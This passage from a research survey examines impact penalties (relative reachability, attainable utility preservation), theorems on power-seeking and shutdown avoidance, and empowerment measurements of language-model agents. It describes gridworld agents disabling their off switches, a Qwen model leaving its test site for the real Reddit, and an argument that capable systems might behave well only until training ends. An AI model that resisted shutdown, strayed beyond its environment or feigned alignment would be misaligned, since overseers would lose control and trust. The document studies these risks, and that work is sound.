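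Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising lost empowerment instead, but found that this penalty would miss some damage. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it could have different options but just as many as before. Relative reachability compares particular states, so it registers the loss of the sushi.

This penalty makes an agent cautious without giving it a general reason to acquire anything. An agent with no task would do best to do nothing, because gaining options earns no reward. An agent with a task may still fetch a key or a tool if the task rewards doing so.

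### Penalising gains as well

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also charges the agent for improving its position. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

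The absolute value penalizes gains and losses equally. Turner and colleagues chose it because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from blocking its own shutdown. Blocking shutdown preserves the agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal, which is a gain compared with being switched off.

Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals made of random numbers and tested the agents in five gridworlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a human. In the off-switch world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. They count leaving the switch alone as the best outcome, even though the agent then never reaches its goal.

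| Agent | Crate | Human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, gains and losses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The two versions of AUP differ only in whether they penalise gains as well as losses, so comparing them isolates the effect of penalising gains. Both spared the crate and the human, so penalising gains did not reduce this kind of caution. It changed the results only by making the agent leave its off switch alone.

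The relative reachability agent failed the vase test because it used the older baseline, in which the agent never acts. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The difference in scores is therefore not good evidence that random goals work better than reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues repeated the off-switch test with the baseline in which the agent never acts. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and those penalized for any change did not. This held whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility, so the effect does not depend on one formula. The same pattern did not appear in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

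The off switch also shows that caution can be hard to separate from acquisition. The agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so avoiding it is caution, just as avoiding a pit is. Yet the penalty counts staying on as a gain, because the agent would otherwise have been switched off. Limiting gains preserved the agent's restraint towards its surroundings but removed some of its self-preservation. A designer may want this combination, but it does not match the distinction between avoiding traps and collecting tools.

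AUP also fails when λ is greater than 1, because the agent then never ends the episode by reaching its goal. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal once the episode is over, so the penalty takes its maximum value and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can obstruct changes that people want.

AUP can also miss delayed effects. A simpler version, which learned without a model, compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing. It passed four of the five tests but disabled the off switch in the other. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch at once incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because an agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The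 version that passed all five tests had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead.

None of the five worlds contains a key, a tool or materials to gather, so they test restraint much more thoroughly than acquisition. In the corridor with the trap and the key, a penalty on gains would also apply to the cells that the key brings within reach. Whether the agent would still fetch the key would depend on λ and the size of its task reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the AUP work in a larger argument about power-seeking agents, but the only lasting advantage an agent can gain in these gridworlds is a disabled off switch.

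More recent work has focused on how to set the penalty's strength, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the penalty on gains and losses but replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the agent is running, so λ no longer has to be chosen by hand, and this adjustment gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee limits acquisition only if acquisition counts as an undesirable outcome, so measuring how many tools or resources such an agent still collects would require a separate experiment.

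## How far do the results carry to other AI agents?

The empowerment experiments, up to the largest demonstration in Crafter, mostly concern agents that value options for their own sake. Most AI agents that companies deploy learn from tasks, human feedback or both, so if one avoids shutdown or collects resources, it needs a different reason. In the off-switch gridworld, for example, the agent without a penalty earned no reward for having options, but it disabled its switch because it could not reach its goal square after a shutdown.

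### Options as ends and as means

An empowerment maximizer and an agent with a set goal behave differently in the corridor with the trap and the key. An empowerment maximizer with a three-step horizon takes the key in cell 3 and stays there without ever opening the door. Suppose instead that the agent starts in cell 2 and has to reach one particular cell. If the goal is cell 7, it takes the key, goes through the door and stops at the end of the corridor, where it can reach only four cells within three steps. If the goal is cell 1, it doesn't take the key.

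The agent needs the key for three of the seven possible goals, but falling into the trap would prevent it from reaching any of the seven. Caution therefore helps with more goals than acquisition does in this world. The opposite would be true in a world with many locked doors and no traps.

A single action, such as taking the key in DoorKey, often fits both explanations. We learn more by checking whether an agent gives up its options once they have served their purpose.

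### What most reward functions favour

If we don't know an agent's goal, we can ask what would help with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about this question for agents that follow the best possible policy for their reward in worlds with a finite number of states.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to place A, where it can stay forever. The right path leads to a junction, from which it can go to B or C and stay there. The three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time. In four of the six possible orders, the best place is B or C, so the agent goes right.

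The proof relies on a symmetry. The right side contains a copy of the left side, with B in place of A, and also contains C. If a reward function makes the agent go left, swapping the rewards of A and B makes it go right. Each reward function that sends the agent left is therefore matched by one that sends it right, and some that send it right have no such match.

The theorem extends this to sets of places or repeating cycles where an agent could stay in the long run. Suppose one such set contains a copy of another and the two don't overlap. Then, for any reward function, at least as many reorderings of its values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. "Most reward functions" is meant in this sense, as a count of reorderings.

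Most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could settle in any of nine other states by staying on, and all ten rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one tenth of the orderings. Most reward functions also favor well-connected positions, because these lead to more states where the agent could settle. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the rewards change, most reward functions still make it best for the player not to die immediately, even though they are unrelated to the usual score. A related result suggests that an agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because it would lose options.

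The theorem gives less support for acquiring resources than for avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance from it, but they only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. To prove this for a given world, one would have to show that the futures available with a resource contain a copy of those available without it. That may not hold if getting the resource uses up something else.

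The agent's time scale matters here as it does for empowerment. If the agent maximizes only the next state's reward, it has no reason to prefer the right path, because the next state on either side is equally likely to have the higher reward.

### Power and empowerment

The same paper defines a measure of power that resembles empowerment. It averages, over many reward functions R, how well an agent could do from a state s:

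POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [best total reward from s − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is close to 1. If the agent can choose among k places to settle, its power is close to k/(k + 1). This is 0.5 for shutdown, which leaves only one place, 0.67 for two places and 0.75 for three. If the horizon is long enough and the outcome is the place where the agent ends up, empowerment in the same states is log₂ k, or 0, 1 and 1.58 bits. The two measures rank these states identically, so agents that seek either would often make the same moves.

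Empowerment and power can also differ. Turner and colleagues describe two worlds in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a final one. In one world it can choose the two states independently, and in the other its first choice restricts the second. Empowerment is the same in both worlds at every horizon, because it counts only the possible states at one moment. Power is greater where the choices are independent, since the agent can then collect the best reward at each stage. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting whole paths could fix this problem with empowerment.

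The agents in the theorem are not rewarded for power, however, and sometimes they do better by going to a less powerful state. In another of the paper's examples, one next state has a power of 0.75 and gives access to three final states, while the other has a power of 0.67 and gives access to two of the same three. Going to the less powerful state is best for two thirds of random reward functions, because the more powerful one is a detour unless the third final state has the highest reward. An empowerment maximizer with a long enough horizon would always take the detour.

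### From optimal policies to trained agents

Trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that both facts limit their results, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry their theorem requires. They expect the main conclusions to generalize but do not claim to have proved that advanced AI systems will seek power.

Another objection is that the vote counts every reordering of a reward function equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. In the fork example, a designer who wants the agent at A will choose one of the two orders that send it there, even though the other four do not. The paper's reply is that it may be difficult to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible for complicated tasks, but it is a claim about designers and does not follow from the count.

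*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals, but questions how much behaviour this idea predicts. In many situations, no general notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, a key to one room and a tool for another may each let the agent do things that the other doesn't. The paper argues that predictions are more reliable if an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option would rank above the others. None of the small worlds in the empowerment experiments offers a comparable choice with other agents present.

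*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect its choices. If more changes redirect it towards a large set of options than away from it, most parameter settings lead it to the large set. This result covers some agents that learn from experience, and the paper illustrates it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. But the result still counts parameter settings, and doesn't establish which of them a developer would use or which goal an agent would learn from them.

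Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this last problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which may differ from the reward its designers wrote. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour during training was the best possible. For example, an agent trained in the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

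Krakovna and Kramar then consider the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If a goal compatible with the training data makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could return to repeatedly by continuing. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one such state creates a goal that fits the training data equally well, because neither state occurred during training. Under this new goal, the agent does better by continuing, because it can collect the higher reward more than once.

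If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour continuing. The share of compatible goals that make the agent avoid shutdown is therefore at least

n ÷ (n + 1)

With nine such states, this is 90%. A state is suitable only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the agent reaches a state in k steps and then stays there, the expected number of discounted visits is γᵏ⁻¹ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The state can therefore be up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, and up to 459 when γ is 0.99. A more patient agent has a higher γ, so more distant states can be suitable, which gives it more reasons to stay on.

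These percentages become predictions only under strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and ask others to examine:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from the compatible set.
- The world has a finite number of states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative, and the agent gives later rewards a high weight.
- From the new situation, the agent cannot reach any state it saw during training.

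The random choice is the hardest to defend. Neural networks generalize in particular ways, so an agent that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations may well accept it in the next. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that training puts no constraint on the reward for shutting down in the new situation. CoinRun supports the weaker point that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but it doesn't involve shutdown.

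The condition on rewards also favours survival from the start. An agent that loses a point at every step, like the one with the can and the picker, can have good reason to stop early. In the argument, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. As with the survival bonus in Crafter, part of the preference for staying on comes from how the designer rewards the agent.

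*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could fail to remove power-seeking from very capable systems. An agent with unintended, far-reaching goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalize misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would reinforce the goals behind it. The agent might then seek power more openly once it recognized that training had ended. The argument concerns systems more general than any in the empowerment experiments. It requires an agent that can tell training from deployment and plan accordingly, which the gridworld agents and the ant cannot do.

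### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied agents much closer to those in commercial use. In these agents, a language model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action, such as clicking a link. Each agent was trying to complete an assigned task, and the researchers measured its empowerment but did not reward it for being empowered.

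Their algorithm, EELMA, works from records of what an agent saw and did. A text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. A neural network then learns to pick out, from a batch of later observations, the one that really followed. It does this both with and without knowing the agent's action. The difference between its two scores estimates how much the action changed the probability of what came later:

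score with action − score without action ≈ log [ p(later state | state, action) / p(later state | state) ]

An action that doubles the probability of the page that follows contributes 1 bit. The average of these contributions over the records estimates the agent's effective empowerment.

The researchers could compare the estimates with direct calculations in two text games: a small grid with movable boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between rods. The estimates were reasonably close when the game described every state in a fixed format. The researchers then had another model reword each description to imitate ordinary language. The average estimate hardly changed in the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi it fell to 0.025 bits, compared with a calculated value of 0.295. That gap is hard to reconcile with the main text, which reports a typical error of only 0.127 bits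 for reworded descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi.

Agents with higher empowerment tended to collect more reward in these games. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the agents a memory of previous steps raised their empowerment. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more empowerment than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families did not show this pattern.

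The larger test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They report strong correlations between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the four sites, but each correlation is calculated from only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures of variety had lower correlations with reward, but a correlation of 0.39 could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p is about 0.14).

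Discounted reward counts a quick success for more than a slow one, and this affects the comparison. On the imitation of the discussion site Reddit, o3 succeeded most often of the three OpenAI models, yet it had the least empowerment:

| Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

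The estimate can also be high for reasons unrelated to the task. In about 41% of its runs on this site, the Qwen model left the test environment for outside pages, mostly the real Reddit. Visiting more varied pages raised its estimated empowerment, but it did poorly at the tasks. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", though they also attribute it to the model confusing the copy of Reddit with the real site. This behavior does not show that the model was looking for more freedom.

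In a second benchmark, τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline requests, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and did better. All the models nearly always failed on retail requests, and the smallest had the most empowerment there because it invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. The twitching ant had high empowerment for much the same reason.

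### Passwords and access

To find out which moments scored high, Song and colleagues changed the imitation shop's administration site so that agents had to log in themselves. The credentials were on a separate page, and the benchmark gave no reward for logging in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The agent rarely entered an invalid username, and a correct one gives no access without the password.

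Logging in is like picking up a key, because it opens pages the agent could not use before. EELMA detected logins without anyone labelling them, which could help people monitor agents that gain access to sensitive systems. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the benchmark's standard instructions state where to find the credentials. The experiment therefore shows that EELMA can detect an agent gaining access it needs for a task. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks power.

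They also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment and performance to be correlated. Under certain assumptions, the square root of effective empowerment cannot exceed a constant times the agent's average reward over random goals. But one assumption implies that the agent's position in the distant future does not depend on where it is now. That rules out traps, so the result cannot help explain caution. The bound is also weak, because it concerns the distant future, and under this assumption present actions carry almost no information about that future.

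### Estimates from recorded behaviour

EELMA measures the control an agent exerted. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates potential empowerment, from recordings alone. The recordings can come from any unknown policy, even one that moved almost at random.

Their method learns 50 skills together with a prediction of where each would take the agent. It builds long-range predictions from single recorded steps, so it can combine parts of different recordings into a path that no agent followed in full. It then adjusts the skills to make their destinations easier to tell apart, while keeping the skills' actions close to the recorded ones. The empowerment estimate for a state measures how well the skills can be told apart when they start there, and it can be at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

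The resulting maps agree with much of what acting agents did in earlier experiments. In a maze, the estimate is highest at the corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It collapses at the entrances to one-way teleporters, which send the agent to a random place. In the arena with the ant and the ball, it peaks around the ball. Along one recorded path, it rises as the ant approaches the ball, drops sharply when the ant kicks it away, and rises again as the ant returns.

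In a recording of a robot arm, the empowerment estimate rises as the gripper reaches for a block and grasps it, but falls while the arm carries the block through the air. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to keep the block, which limits what else it can do. The estimate is high once the arm has put the block down, when it can pick the block up again or move away. An empowerment maximizer may therefore prefer to keep an object within reach rather than hold it.

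This evidence is qualitative, because nobody can calculate the exact values in these continuous worlds. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by whether they matched what one would expect from the layout. They also adapted four other estimators to recorded data, and these produced noisier or unusable maps. The recordings also limit the method, because the estimate has little basis for assigning value to a tool if no recording shows an agent using it.

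Garg and colleagues used the estimate to help agents learn tasks such as steering the ant through a maze. They gave each agent a bonus based on the highest empowerment anywhere along its path, so it lost nothing by moving on. An ordinary reward for empowerment might have made the agent stay in a state with high empowerment. The bonus shrank to zero halfway through training. With five training runs per comparison, it improved learning in five combinations of task and dataset and did no harm in the others. These agents visited positions with many options while learning, but by the end of training they were rewarded only for the task.

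### Training a language model on its own empowerment

None of these studies trained a language-model agent to increase its own empowerment. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective for such agents in future research. The closest work they cite, by Ellis and co-workers, applied empowerment to single tokens, the word fragments a language model produces, to train agents that empower humans.

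An experiment of this kind would first have to deal with the estimator's known errors. An agent rewarded for EELMA's score could raise it by leaving the test site or by provoking varied error messages, as some of the Qwen models already did without that reward. To test for acquisition, the experimenters could give the site credentials that the assigned task does not require, and count how often the agent collects them with and without the empowerment reward. A test for caution could include an action that permanently locks the agent out of the site.
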